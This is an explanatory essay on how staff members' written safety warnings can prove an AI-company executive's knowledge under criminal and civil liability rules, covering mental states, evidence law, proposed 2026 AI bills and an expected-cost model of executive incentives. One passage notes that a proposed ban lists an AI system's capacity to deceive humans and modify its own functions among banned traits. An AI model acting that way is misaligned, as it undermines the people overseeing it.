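# Written safety warnings as leverage for dissenting staff when executives are liable for what they knew

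## When liability depends on what an executive knew

Knowledge-based liability is any legal rule that punishes a person only if they knew of a fact or a risk, or consciously disregarded it. Most serious crimes work this way, and so do some parts of civil law. To get a conviction under such a rule, a prosecutor must prove the defendant's state of mind as well as a bad outcome. State of mind usually has to be inferred from what the defendant said, did and received. This evidence can include a written warning, meaning any lasting record in which a staff member tells someone with authority that a product or decision is dangerous.

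The subject now matters at companies that build advanced AI, because some of their staff consider the work dangerous. When two members of Congress proposed a ban on superintelligent AI in September 2026, current employees of AI companies signed on in support, as Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*. One of them, a software engineer at Google DeepMind, said that the most likely outcome of the present course was "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Some commentators argue that knowledge-based liability gives such people real influence, since an executive who overrides a written warning leaves evidence that could later convict them. Others reply that it encourages companies to stop staff from writing warnings and to keep those who write them away from decisions. The disagreement is mostly about incentives, which depend on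 what a prosecutor has to prove and how an employee's email can help prove it.

### From purpose to strict liability

American lawyers take much of their vocabulary for mental states from the Model Penal Code. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, published the Code in 1962 as a template for state legislatures. It distinguishes four mental states, from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. Strict liability requires none of these.

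Suppose an AI company sells hospitals a model that checks drug orders. Ten days before the launch, an engineer emails the chief executive. He writes that the model approved a fatal dose of an opioid painkiller in 3 of 200 test orders for patients with kidney failure, and that the launch should wait until his team has found out why. The chief executive launches on schedule. Over the next few months, twelve patients with kidney failure die after the model approves the same kind of dose.

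| Mental state | What a prosecutor must prove about the chief executive | Homicide offence under the Code | What the email contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Killing patients was her conscious object | Murder | Almost nothing |
| Knowledge | She was practically certain that the launch would kill | Murder | Something, if the numbers made deaths close to inevitable |
| Recklessness | She was aware of a substantial and unjustifiable risk of death and went ahead | Manslaughter, up to 10 years (murder, if she showed extreme indifference to human life) | Often the central exhibit |
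| Negligence | She should have been aware of the risk, whether or not she was | Negligent homicide, up to 5 years | Useful, but the case can stand without it |
| Strict liability | She launched the product and it killed | None | No bearing on guilt |

If hospitals send the model 10,000 orders a month for patients with kidney failure, an error rate of 3 in 200 means it approves about 150 fatal doses a month. Even if nurses and pharmacists catch nearly all of them, someone will probably die, and a prosecutor could call that practical certainty and argue that it counts as knowledge. But criminal law has generally not found knowledge where the deaths are statistical and nobody can say in advance who the victims will be. For example, a contractor who builds a large enough dam can predict that workers will die, but the law does not treat the contractor as a murderer.

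Most arguments about warnings are therefore about recklessness. The Code's definition covers a person who "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", if doing so is a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave. The defence can dispute nearly every word. "Substantial" has no fixed threshold, and a small chance of many deaths may be enough. Whether a risk is "unjustifiable" depends partly on the product's benefits, so if the model also catches dosing errors that human pharmacists miss, the chief executive may argue that waiting would have led to more deaths than launching. "Consciously" separates recklessness from negligence, and the email is most relevant to this word. Someone who never thought of the danger may be careless, even disgracefully so, but is not reckless. Under the Code, that difference can mean up to five more years in prison.

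The Code is only a template, and legislatures have departed from it. California, where several of the largest AI developers have their headquarters, allows a conviction for involuntary manslaughter based on criminal negligence, which a jury judges by what a reasonable person would have realised. According to *Artificial Guilt?*, Just Security's guide for lawyers on criminal liability and generative AI, most ordinary criminal statutes require that the defendant acted "knowingly", meaning with awareness of the facts that made the conduct criminal. The Code's drafters disliked strict liability enough to attach no prison term to an offence without a mental state. Legislatures have been more willing to use strict liability in some regulated trades, and there are proposals to do the same for AI.

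Convictions can be hard to win even when the charge is recklessness. Just Security recounts how Indiana prosecuted Ford for reckless homicide after a fire in a Pinto's fuel tank killed three people. Prosecutors argued that Ford's executives knew about the flaw and disregarded it to save money, but the jury acquitted (the defendant was the company, so no executive faced prison). When a self-driving car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, prosecutors found "no basis for criminal liability" on the part of the car company or its engineers. They instead charged the backup driver, who was distracted by a streaming device.

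### How an email becomes evidence

Before a jury sees the engineer's email, someone must show, among other things, that it reached the chief executive. The address line and server logs can prove delivery, and a reply is stronger evidence that she read it. If the engineer had written only to his own manager, and the manager had told nobody, the email would be weak evidence against the chief executive, because her liability depends on what she herself knew. It might still count against the company. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a federal appeals court approved an instruction telling jurors that a bank's knowledge was the total of what its employees knew, although other courts have been wary of combining employees' knowledge in this way. A warning that never reaches the chief executive may therefore help to convict the company but not her. This is the legal reason for an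 escalation memo, a written warning sent above the author's own manager to someone who can stop the decision.

An emailed warning can serve as evidence only if it survives. Companies may routinely delete old messages until they can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit. After that, the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure require them to take reasonable steps to keep relevant electronic records. If a company loses records because it didn't take those steps, and it intended to deprive the other side of them, the judge may tell the jury to presume that the contents were unfavourable to the company. Destroying records to obstruct a federal investigation is itself a crime, with a maximum sentence of 20 years.

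In a civil suit, the other side gets the email through discovery, in which each party must hand over relevant documents, including damaging ones. In a criminal investigation, investigators usually use a subpoena, a formal demand for documents or testimony. A company cannot refuse on the ground that the records would incriminate it, because the constitutional protection against self-incrimination belongs to individuals, not corporations. An executive who holds records on the company's behalf cannot refuse on that ground either. Investigators often want to know first who was in charge of what. Florida opened a criminal investigation of OpenAI in April 2026, and the state Attorney General's office's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* lists, among other records, a chart of the company's executives, directors and senior managers on each of three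 dates. Investigators can use such a chart to work out whose messages to request.

Privilege is the main exception. It keeps confidential communications with a lawyer out of evidence if they were made to get legal advice. In *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), the Supreme Court held that the privilege can cover what ordinary employees tell the company's lawyers for that purpose, but not the underlying facts. If the engineer had written to the company's general counsel to ask whether the launch would be lawful, a court would probably treat his message as privileged, but it would not treat the test results that way. Copying a lawyer on an email to the chief executive does not turn a safety warning into a request for legal advice. The privilege also belongs to the company, so the engineer cannot waive it, even if he wants a jury to read what he wrote.

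The last obstacle is the rule against hearsay. Under the Federal Rules of Evidence, a party generally cannot use a statement made outside court to prove that what it asserts is true, and the engineer's "3 of 200" looks like such a statement. But the prosecutor can offer the email to prove notice, meaning that someone told the chief executive of the risk, whether or not she believed it. Notice does not depend on whether the engineer was right, so the hearsay rule does not apply. If the defence argues that his tests were badly designed, that disputes the email's content but does not keep the email from the jury. The judge can tell jurors to treat the email only as proof of notice, and can exclude it if the danger of unfair prejudice substantially outweighs its value as evidence.

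What the email can prove also depends on who is on trial. The rules of evidence treat an employee's statement about a matter within their job as the employer's own, so the prosecutor can often use the email against the company to prove both the error rate and that the company was warned of it. It is harder to use the email this way against the chief executive personally, because the engineer works for the company, not for her, and courts tend to look for some direct line of responsibility between her and the engineer. In her trial, the prosecutor may have to prove the danger another way, such as by calling the engineer as a witness or having an expert repeat the tests.

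### Received is not the same as believed

Notice establishes that the warning arrived, but recklessness requires that the chief executive was aware of the risk. She may not have opened the email, or may have only skimmed it. She may have read it carefully and thought the engineer was mistaken. The head of a large company can receive many warnings, some of them wrong, but a jury hears about the one that came true, and already knows that people died.

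Disbelief is a weaker defence than it sounds, however, because recklessness concerns awareness of a *risk* and not certainty about a result. Suppose the chief executive says that she gave the engineer one chance in five of being right. She has then admitted to knowing of a one-in-five chance that her product would approve fatal doses, and few jurors would call that insubstantial. To escape, she must have thought the warning so unlikely to be correct that no substantial risk remained. It helps her a great deal if she had a reason for thinking so, such as a second team that repeated the tests and found nothing. What she did after reading the email may therefore count for as much as the email. A reply saying that the company could not miss the launch date again would suggest that she had understood the danger and weighed it against the schedule. (If she took care never to open such messages,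 a prosecutor could turn to wilful blindness, the doctrine under which courts may treat deliberately avoiding confirmation of a probable fact as knowledge.)

*People v. Knoller*, a California case that Just Security also describes, shows how warnings can help prove what a defendant knew. Marjorie Knoller and her husband kept two large dogs, which killed a neighbour in the hallway of their building. People had told Knoller that the dogs had killed livestock, and had advised her to muzzle and train them. There had also been about 30 incidents in which the dogs were out of control or threatened people and other dogs. A jury convicted her of second-degree murder and lesser offences, and the California Supreme Court later held that the murder charge required awareness of engaging in conduct that endangers another person's life. The warnings helped prove that awareness, but so did the incidents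 Knoller had lived through and her admission that she was not strong enough to control the dogs. An executive usually has less first-hand knowledge of a model than Knoller had of her dogs.

Some crimes require that an executive intended the harm, not just that she fully believed it would happen. Suppose instead that the model works as intended, but a user persuades it to help him poison twelve people. If the prosecutor charges the chief executive with aiding the poisoner, the law typically requires that she meant the crime to succeed. An email warning that somebody would use the model to kill would prove that she foresaw the killing, but not that she wanted it.

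The federal case against FedEx ran into this difficulty. In 2014 the Justice Department indicted the company for shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies, alleging that two federal agencies and Congress had told it several times that the practices were unlawful. Four days into the trial, the department dropped the charges without explaining why. The judge had doubted that prosecutors could prove FedEx knew of the illegal drugs and intended them to be distributed. He had also asked to hear from two drug enforcement agents who dealt with FedEx regularly and had never told it to stop shipping for any online pharmacy. By contrast, when managers of Backpage, a website that carried prostitution advertisements, went to trial, prosecutors had evidence that the company had edited the advertisements and coached advertisers on evading its moderation. The jury convicted three of the managers.

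A prosecutor might avoid having to prove purpose by charging the chief executive with reckless homicide in her own right. The case would then depend again on what she knew, and also on whether the poisoner's own decision broke the chain of causation between her launch and the deaths.

### Civil rules that turn on knowledge

The families of the twelve patients would probably sue long before anyone faced a criminal charge. They might not need the email to win ordinary compensation, because negligence depends on what a reasonable company would have done, and some product-liability claims do not require fault.

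Knowledge matters again for punitive damages, which courts award on top of compensation to punish the defendant. In California a plaintiff must prove malice, oppression or fraud by clear and convincing evidence, and malice includes despicable conduct with a "willful and conscious disregard of the rights or safety of others". To collect punitive damages from a company over something an employee did, the plaintiff must also show that an officer, director or managing agent knew of the danger in advance, authorised the conduct or approved it afterwards. It therefore matters who the warning email was addressed to, for much the same reason as in a criminal trial.

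Directors can also be liable for failing to oversee the company. In Delaware, where a large share of American companies are incorporated, shareholders can sue them on the company's behalf. These suits are called *Caremark* claims, after a 1996 decision. Shareholders must prove bad faith, which is much harder to prove than carelessness. They must show that the directors made no genuine attempt to set up a system for reporting risks, or that they set one up and then consciously ignored the risks reported through it. A Delaware court extended the duty of oversight to corporate officers in 2023. A safety warning in the papers for a board meeting is strong evidence in such a case. It is also easier to obtain than an email between an engineer and a manager, because Delaware law gives shareholders with a proper purpose a right to inspect core board materials before they sue, while they usually can't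 get the email until discovery.

### Mental states in the AI proposals of 2026

Illinois Senate Bill 3444 would make liability depend on knowledge in cases where it often does not now. According to the synopsis in the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444* (2026), the developer of a frontier model (one of the most capable AI systems) would not be liable for "critical harms" if it "did not intentionally or recklessly cause" them and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) puts the threshold for a critical harm at death or serious injury to 100 or more people, or more than $1 billion in property damage. If twelve patients died, their families could still sue under ordinary law. If a hundred died and the developer had published both documents, the families would have to show that it acted intentionally or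 recklessly, and an emailed warning that they could previously have done without might become their main evidence.

Much of their case would depend on the meaning of "recklessly". Criminal courts usually require actual awareness of the risk, but civil courts often call a defendant reckless for ignoring a danger so obvious that they should have known of it, as the Supreme Court observed in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). If an Illinois court read the word in the civil sense, a developer could lose the shield without proof that anyone had warned it. The law professor Anat Lior told Munis that intentional or reckless conduct is not a common standard for companies in highly dangerous activities, since the state of mind behind the harm typically "does not matter". She also said that intent would be very hard to prove in a case about AI. OpenAI supported the bill, and Anthropic opposed it as "a get-out-of-jail-free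 card". Senator Bill Cunningham filed the bill on 4 February 2026, and the Senate referred it to its Assignments committee the same day. Experts told Munis in April that it was unlikely to pass. If it does not, it lapses when the current General Assembly ends in January 2027.

The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban artificial superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department has set rules. Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes advanced AI as systems trained with 10^25 or more operations. Sanders and Casar's summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, proposes up to 20 years in prison for any person who "attempts to violate or circumvent" the pauses and prohibitions.

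The summary specifies no mental state for that penalty, but that does not make it strict liability. An attempt in criminal law ordinarily requires purpose, and it is hard to circumvent a rule by accident. When a federal criminal statute does not specify a mental state, the Supreme Court also generally presumes that the defendant must have known the facts that made the conduct criminal. Under this bill, those facts would be about the model's abilities, not about deaths. The useful warning would therefore be an engineer telling the chief executive that the system now matched human performance across a broad range of tasks, or had acquired one of the "superintelligence precursor characteristics" that the bill would also ban. Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) lists a system's capacity to deceive humans and to modify its own functions among these characteristics.

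A private warning may add little to a prosecutor's case. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'superintelligence' ban would criminalize today's AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If so, developers could hardly claim ignorance, and a prosecutor could prove notice from public test results. The bill had no number when its sponsors unveiled it on 23 September 2026, and Cappelletti thought it unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. It lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

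Florida's proposal is the hardest to classify. On 8 September 2026 the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, called for criminal penalties against companies that own, control or distribute AI systems that take part in crimes. His office had not released full legislative language when The Capitolist's *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes* (2026) was published. According to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies*, the penalties would apply to companies whose products "aid or abet" criminal activity. For a human accomplice those words imply purpose, and the law has no settled way of attributing a purpose to a chatbot. A statute could instead base liability on what people at the company knew, or hold the company responsible for the chatbot's output whatever anyone knew. The choice would make a great difference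 to the author of a warning. Legislators could borrow a knowledge-based formula from a separate bill on companion chatbots, the Florida Senate's *CS for SB 482* (2026), whose title provides for liability for "knowing or reckless violations". Uthmeier plans to seek legislation in the regular session that begins in March 2027.

The penalties Uthmeier announced, which include fines, restitution and suspension of business in the state, apply to companies. Florida's suit against OpenAI does name the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, but the suit is civil, not criminal. Uthmeier acknowledged that a company cannot be jailed, and said his office was looking into how far executives were involved in what chatbots did. WLRN's *Uthmeier wants penalties for corporations with AI chatbots that contribute to crimes* (2026) quotes one of the questions he listed: "How aware were they of the behaviors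 of the crimes that took place?"

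## The case that a written objection gives staff leverage

Uthmeier's question is easier to answer if somebody warned the executive about the danger by email. In *The 6D effect* (short for "Duty to Due Diligence from Discoverable Documentation of Dangers"), the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper (2023) reasoned that plaintiffs struggle to hold a company liable for a risk when they can't prove the company knew of it, and that an emailed warning obtained through discovery can supply the proof. A company that foresees this may become more careful as soon as the email arrives. Casper advised people who work on frontier AI to insist on discussing dangers in writing and, if the harm they predicted happens, to make sure the court learns of their warning.

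Lawyers who defend companies share his premise. Herrick's *It Only Takes One Document to Bring Down the House*, a law firm's guidance on internal messages, points out that everyone who receives a sensitive email may become a witness at trial.

Casper's examples are weaker than his reasoning. He cited the Pinto litigation against Ford, a settlement over the Grenfell Tower fire in London, which killed 72 people, and a class action against the chemical maker 3M. None of them shows one email deciding a case. The Grenfell settlement produced no ruling on what the building's managers knew. An appeals court ordered the 3M case dismissed, and the plaintiffs who beat Ford relied most heavily on a witness. But even without a perfect precedent, an executive can still worry about an email if she thinks it makes her own punishment more likely.

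### Two ways a warning can change a decision

Suppose an engineer tells a chief executive in private that a model has failed a safety test. If the executive postpones the launch because she now thinks the model is dangerous, the warning has had an information effect. That could happen under any liability rule, or none. Now suppose she ignores the spoken warning and postpones the launch only when she gets the same warning by email. She has learned nothing new about the model, but someone could now more easily punish her later for ignoring the danger. This evidence effect depends on the liability rule and would disappear under strict liability.

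The evidence effect matters most to an employee who has already lost the argument. He usually can't block a launch himself, and the people who can may have heard his reasons and rejected them. He could resign, as the researcher Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026 and called on other employees to follow his lead (Fortune, 2026). But someone who resigns has no part in the next decision, and may leave behind no record of any specific danger. He can instead write a memo in an afternoon, without having to persuade the executive that he is right or find a regulator or journalist willing to listen, though he could still lose his job.

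It also builds on what dissenting staff already tend to do. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI) reviewed whistleblowing cases at AI and technology companies. In most of them, insiders raised their concerns internally first, and they usually went outside the company only after that failed.

### The executive's calculation

Suppose an executive thinks a release has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. If a court holds her personally liable, it will cost her $50 million. Delaying the release would cost her $200,000. Without a memo, she puts her chance of being held liable after a disaster at 5%, because she could plausibly say that nobody told her. With a memo on file, she puts it at 40%. Her expected cost of releasing is the chance of harm, times the chance of liability if harm occurs, times $50 million:

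- Without the memo: 0.02 × 0.05 × $50 million = $50,000
- With the memo: 0.02 × 0.40 × $50 million = $400,000

Without the memo, releasing is better for the executive than delaying, but the memo makes delaying the better choice. The memo would not change her choice if she thought the danger was much smaller or much larger.

| Her estimate of the chance of harm | Expected cost of releasing, no memo | Expected cost of releasing, memo on file | Cheaper choice |
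|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $12,500 | $100,000 | Release either way |
| 2% | $50,000 | $400,000 | Release without the memo, delay with it |
| 10% | $250,000 | $2 million | Delay either way |

The break-even chance of harm is 8% without the memo and 1% with it, so the memo changes her decision only if her own estimate falls between the two. Below 1%, going ahead is still in her interest despite the memo, and above 8%, self-interest would have stopped her even without it.

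The two effects together can lead her to delay when neither would alone. Suppose she starts out thinking the chance of harm is 0.5%, and the engineer's reasons would raise her estimate to 2% if she accepted them. If he persuades her in conversation but writes nothing down, her chance of liability stays at 5%, releasing costs her $50,000, and she goes ahead. If he writes a memo that doesn't persuade her, releasing costs her $100,000 and she still goes ahead. If the memo does persuade her, releasing costs her $400,000 and she delays.

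This also limits what an employee can achieve by exaggerating. The memo hurts the executive only if the harm happens, so if she is confident that it won't, she multiplies the $50 million by a probability near zero. An engineer who invents a danger therefore gets much less leverage than one who has found a danger the executive privately suspects is real.

The figures are invented, and two of them may make the argument look stronger than it is. The cost of delay may be too low, since an executive who owns $1 billion of her company's stock loses $1 million if a delay lowers the share price by 0.1%. At that cost, she would release at a 2% chance of harm even with the memo on file, and would delay only above 5%. The argument also assumes that she pays the $50 million herself, but companies commonly insure their executives and reimburse them for judgments. Delaware allows reimbursement only for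 officers who acted in good faith, so the memo might help to disqualify her, but she may still reasonably expect the company to pay. Criminal liability avoids this problem because nobody else can serve her prison sentence, although convictions are harder to get.

The company's own liability depends less on the memo, because, as Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, notes, frontier AI developers already owe a general duty of reasonable care to everyone they foreseeably put at risk. The memo is most useful as evidence against an individual executive who would otherwise be hard to hold liable.

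### Which warnings count

Some of the most useful rulings on when a letter proves knowledge come from prison cases. In *Farmer v Brennan*, the U.S. Supreme Court applied the criminal law's test of recklessness to prison officials who fail to protect a prisoner, which requires that the official was actually aware of the risk. Prisoners often try to meet that test by pointing to letters they sent, and judges have had to decide when a letter is enough.

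In *Vance v. Peters* (1996), the Seventh Circuit held that a letter can establish an official's knowledge of a risk if its "content and manner of transmission" alert the official to it, and that an official who then declines to act may be showing deliberate disregard. Jackie Vance had waited thirteen days for proper treatment of a broken arm. She and two other prisoners wrote to the warden and got no answer. The trial judge thought that senior officials could not be expected to involve themselves in such details, but the appeals judges said this went too far. Vance still lost, because she had little evidence beyond the letters and the officials' failure to answer them.

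For a company memo, the manner of transmission mostly means whether the memo reached the person who decides. The Illinois State Bar Association's *Horshaw v. Casper* (2018) summarizes another prison case, in which the former warden conceded that he would have put a prisoner in protective custody if he had received the man's letter about a threat. His only defence in the Seventh Circuit was that he never received it, and the judges sent the case back because the two sides disputed that fact. The recipient may also need to have read the warning. According to Prison Legal News' *Knowledge of Risk May Establish 8th Amendment Liability* (1997), the Sixth Circuit held that an investigator's report was enough to make supervisors liable for failing to protect a prisoner, "if they read it".

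The memo must also be specific. A warning that advanced AI could be catastrophic adds little to what executives in the industry have already heard. Corporate Compliance Insights explains that plaintiffs in negligence cases can point to widely recognised categories of AI risk to show that a harm was foreseeable, but proving conscious disregard requires more. The researcher should say which model failed which test and what could happen if the company releases it, but does not have to predict the disaster exactly. In a case described in Prison Legal News' *No Interlocutory Appeal on Supervisory Liability When Guard Stabs Prisoner*, the judges required a prisoner's complaint to identify a specific threat, but not the precise act that followed.

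The memo also has to be preserved. Companies' duty to keep records covers much of this, but executives also write from accounts the company doesn't control. Morrison Foerster's *Red Flags Everywhere!*, a law firm's guidance for directors, describes a Delaware case in which two directors of a social media company discussed its business on personal email and failed to preserve the messages. One had regularly deleted emails more than 30 days old. The court considered sanctions against both, so losing a warning can itself create a legal problem.

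Finally, someone has to be able to trace the harm to the decision. The 3M case failed on this point. The appeals court ordered its dismissal in November 2023, according to the American Bar Association's *Sixth Circuit Vacates District Court's Class Certification*, although Casper wrote that it ended in a ruling against the company. The plaintiff had sued over PFAS, a family of thousands of long-lasting chemicals made by thousands of companies, and had not plausibly linked the chemicals in his blood to each defendant. No warning in a company's files could have supplied that link. AI developers could benefit from the same difficulty if, for example, an attacker used several companies' models and left no logs. Harm from a chatbot conversation is much easier to trace when the developer has stored the conversation.

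Some of the staff who object most strongly fear that AI will kill everyone, and no executive could be tried after that. A memo about extinction can have an information effect, but its evidence effect is close to zero. To get leverage from the law, staff have to write about smaller disasters, after which executives could still be tried.

### What makes a memo strong evidence

Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Morton Thiokol, which built the space shuttle's booster rockets, wrote a memo that has most of the features a prosecutor would want. He addressed it to the vice president of engineering on 31 July 1985, six months before the shuttle *Challenger* broke apart and killed its crew of seven. The memo was about the O-rings, the rubber seals that kept hot gas from escaping through the boosters' joints. Boisjoly later reproduced the text in *Pre-Disaster Background*.

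Boisjoly's memo warned that a seal in one type of joint could fail, and that the result would be "a catastrophe of the highest order". Nobody who read this could later claim to have taken it for a maintenance problem. As evidence, he cited a recent flight on which the main seal in another type of joint had never sealed and gas had eroded the backup. Such evidence makes it harder for an executive to say that she dismissed the warning as speculation, and it gives anyone who disagrees something specific to answer. Boisjoly's boss signed the memo to show that he agreed, which would make it hard to portray Boisjoly as a lone eccentric.

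The remedy a warning proposes matters because a jury deciding whether a risk was unjustifiable can compare the danger with what avoiding it would have required. Boisjoly asked for a full-time team with the authority to fix the joints, and warned that without one the company risked losing a flight. He did not ask the company to stop flying in the meantime, and he did not mention cold weather, although tests that March had shown that the seals responded badly to it. Managers officially formed the team, which first met on 15 August. An executive on trial could have said that she did what he asked. If an engineer wants a launch stopped but does not say so, his memo may help the defence.

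A dated receipt prevents an executive from using the warden's defence in *Horshaw*. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (1986) included Boisjoly's memo among the exhibits from its hearings, but his later warnings were easier to lose. On 4 October he wrote a blunt report on the team's lack of support and gave it to his boss's secretary. He received no comments and never learned whether its contents went further up the company.

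Asking for a reply would have helped, even if none came. If an executive ignores a direct question about whether the launch will go ahead, her silence is harder to explain than silence after a routine report. The question also makes a busy executive less likely to miss the warning by honest mistake. *Judging Truth from Memory* (Popplewell, 2023), a lecture by an English appeal judge, describes a similar oversight in an experiment where viewers counted how often a group of students passed a ball. Half of them failed to notice a person in a gorilla suit walk through the group.

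A memo can also protect its author. One reader of Casper's post pointed out that after a disaster, companies may blame a junior employee and call him a rogue. An engineer who can produce his own written warning has a good answer to that charge. Under knowledge-based liability, however, the memo also proves what he knew. If he writes that a model could kill people and then signs the form approving its release, a prosecutor could use his warning against him. He is safest if he had no power to stop the release, told someone who did, and didn't later sign off on the decision.

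### Could testimony do the same work?

Another reader doubted that a written warning adds much to a spoken one. An engineer willing to put a warning in writing would presumably also be willing to testify that he gave one aloud. The company might then admit that he spoke up and argue that he was wrong, because if it said that no record existed, the plaintiff could show the jury the communication policy that had discouraged staff from making one.

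The Pinto litigation supports this objection. In *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co* (California Court of Appeal, 1981), the plaintiffs' principal witness on what management knew was Harley Copp, a former Ford executive who had run the crash-testing programme. He testified that top management approved the car knowing that its fuel tank could rupture in low-speed collisions and that fixes were cheap. He also described conversations in which two other engineers had complained that management wouldn't change the design if it cost money, so the jury heard their complaints without a memo. But documents also supported his testimony, including a report on the savings from deferring fixes, which managers had discussed at a meeting in April 1971, and few junior engineers could speak about top management's decisions with his authority.

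A junior engineer may face several managers who say they don't recall the conversation. One reader claimed that lawyers won't take such cases without written proof. The managers may be sincere. Popplewell warned that memory is especially unreliable about what someone knew or believed, and that people who go into a meeting hoping for agreement tend to hear it. An executive who badly wanted to launch might remember a grave warning as a mild one. In a case summarised by Reed Smith, another law firm, the witnesses accepted that their memories, unless refreshed, were missing or unreliable.

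Judges often prefer documents for this reason. In 2013 the English judge George Leggatt advised colleagues trying commercial cases to place "little if any reliance at all" on recollections of what people said in meetings, according to 1COR's *Gestmin v Credit Suisse* (2021). In *United States v. Gypsum Co*, a 1948 antitrust case, the U.S. Supreme Court likewise gave little weight to alleged conspirators' denials that conflicted with documents. Popplewell thought the preference for documents had gone too far, since even a note made the same day can be mistaken. American juries are also free to believe a convincing witness. Still, Popplewell observed that cases often settle when the record is clear, which matters to an executive deciding whether to risk a trial.

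A missing record doesn't always help the company. 33 Bedford Row's *The Importance of Contemporary Documents* quotes Mary Arden, an English appeal judge, as saying that a court may draw inferences from the absence of documents that probably once existed, if the party relying on the oral evidence is responsible for not producing them. But nobody expects a corridor conversation to produce a document, and the defence can ask the engineer why he never put his warning in writing.

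Timing also matters, because an employee wants leverage before the harm and a witness helps the plaintiff only afterwards. The sceptical reader suggested that the engineer could tell the executive he would testify. She might take that seriously, but she knows that he could forget the details, lose interest or change his mind, whereas he can't take back a memo already on the company's servers. In the worked example, where the chance of harm is 2%, the memo would be unnecessary only if the executive already thought that his testimony gave her a 20% chance of being held liable, which is the break-even point.

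### Other engineers may disagree

The same reader thought the company would rely on a second opinion in its defence. It would say that it took the engineer's warning to other engineers, who disagreed with him, and that it made an honest mistake in trusting them. This is probably an executive's best answer to a charge of recklessness.

An executive who wants to rely on a second opinion has to have another team check the engineer's results, which he may have had trouble getting anyone to do before he wrote the memo. If the team finds that he was right, the executive is in a worse position than before. The company loses little if he was wrong, because the release was less dangerous than he thought.

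A memo may not delay the release if the executive picks reviewers who will tell her what she wants to hear. Suppose a favourable review cuts her chance of liability from 40% to 15%. At a 2% chance of harm, her expected cost of releasing falls to $150,000, and she goes ahead without delay. A detailed memo makes such a review harder to pass off as convincing, because a jury can see whether the reviewers repeated the failed test or avoided it. But an executive can often get some protection this way, so a memo is more likely to get the danger examined than to stop the release.

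### Too many memos

If a memo protects its author, everyone has a reason to write one. A reader of the post observed that an endless list of speculative dangers is as useless as an empty one, because nobody can find the real dangers in it. Another thought the tactic was a kind of defection, and that if many people used it, an organisation would find it much harder to get anything done.

Courts have not always accepted the number of complaints as an excuse for failing to look into them. When a guard stabbed a prisoner, the warden argued that he could not be expected to look into every complaint because prisoners filed more than 6,000 a year. Prison Legal News reports that the appeals court quickly rejected this argument, though the case had not yet gone to trial. Prison officials owe special duties to people who can't leave, though, and a jury might have more sympathy for an executive who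 received too many messages to read.

Even if every memo counts as notice, a flood of them weakens the leverage of each one. Suppose an executive would take a single warning to mean a 2% chance of harm. If she receives a hundred and knows that most are defensive, she may put the chance for any particular one at 0.5%, which is too low to change her decision. Staff therefore have to make their serious warnings stand out. A memo with test results and a manager's signature does so because it is harder to produce than a vague worry. A company that wants to find the serious warnings can also assign someone to sort the memos and send the best ones to the top.

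### Precautions that help nobody

An engineer who works on trains replied to Casper with an account of how an email led to louder horns. American regulations set an allowable range for a horn's volume, which he considered too loud for residential areas. Manufacturers used to build horns that met the rule at full blast but that drivers could sound more softly. Then someone pointed out in an email that a driver could blow the horn in a way that broke the rule, and new trains have louder horns as a result. The engineer said this saves no lives and disturbs everyone who lives near the tracks, but the lawyers will never have to argue about the email in court. Other readers added that an email can be expensive even when its author is wrong, because the company has to pay lawyers to prove it.

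Part of the answer is that the horn email described a breach of a rule, and a company usually can't defend a breach by showing that the neighbours preferred it. Recklessness leaves more room for a defence, because the executive can argue that the benefits of going ahead justified the risk, and it helps her if she wrote down her reasons at the time. But the engineer's complaint also shows a real gap in the executive's calculation, which includes her own losses from a delay or a possible lawsuit but leaves out the neighbours' sleep and the patients who would have benefited from an earlier release.

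When the danger is very large, the same gap leaves the executive far less cautious than she should be, even with the memo on file. Suppose a release has a 0.5% chance of killing 1,000 people. At $13 million per life, roughly the figure the US Department of Transportation uses, the expected loss to the public is $65 million, while the executive's own expected cost is $100,000. With horns, she will often be too cautious instead, because the public loses little from the danger and she can easily avoid an argument.

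## The case that such liability rewards executives for not being told

Before an executive has to decide whether to override a memo, she chooses who sits on the launch team, who sees the test results, and whether an engineer can write to her without going through his manager. If a written warning can make her easier to punish, she has a reason to make those choices in a way that keeps warnings from reaching her.

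The $50 million example shows how strong that reason can be. Suppose an engineer discovers that a release has a 2% chance of causing serious harm. If he tells the executive in a memo, she delays, which costs her $200,000. If she never hears about it, she releases on schedule at an expected cost of $50,000, so hearing a true warning leaves her $150,000 worse off.

| Chance of harm | Her cost if she gets the memo | Her cost if she never hears | Better for her |
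|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $100,000 (she releases) | $12,500 | Not hearing |
| 2% | $200,000 (she delays) | $50,000 | Not hearing |
| 10% | $200,000 (she delays) | $250,000 | Hearing |
| 50% | $200,000 (she delays) | $1.25 million | Hearing |

She would like to hear only about dangers above 8%, but she has to decide whether to keep a channel open before anyone knows what the engineers will find. Hearing about a 50% danger saves her $1.05 million, while hearing about a 2% danger costs her $150,000. If she expects more than seven 2% dangers for each 50% danger, she does better with the channel closed. False alarms make an open channel even more expensive.

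Courts could change her preference by being less forgiving of ignorance. For a 2% danger, her chance of liability after a disaster nobody warned her about would have to rise from 5% to 20% before hearing a warning left her no worse off than not hearing it. A larger penalty could have the same effect, since even an executive who knew nothing might lose in court. The penalty would have to be $200 million if her chance of liability were 5%, or $1 billion if she shielded herself from warnings well enough to reduce that chance to 1%.

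### When ignorance is cheap

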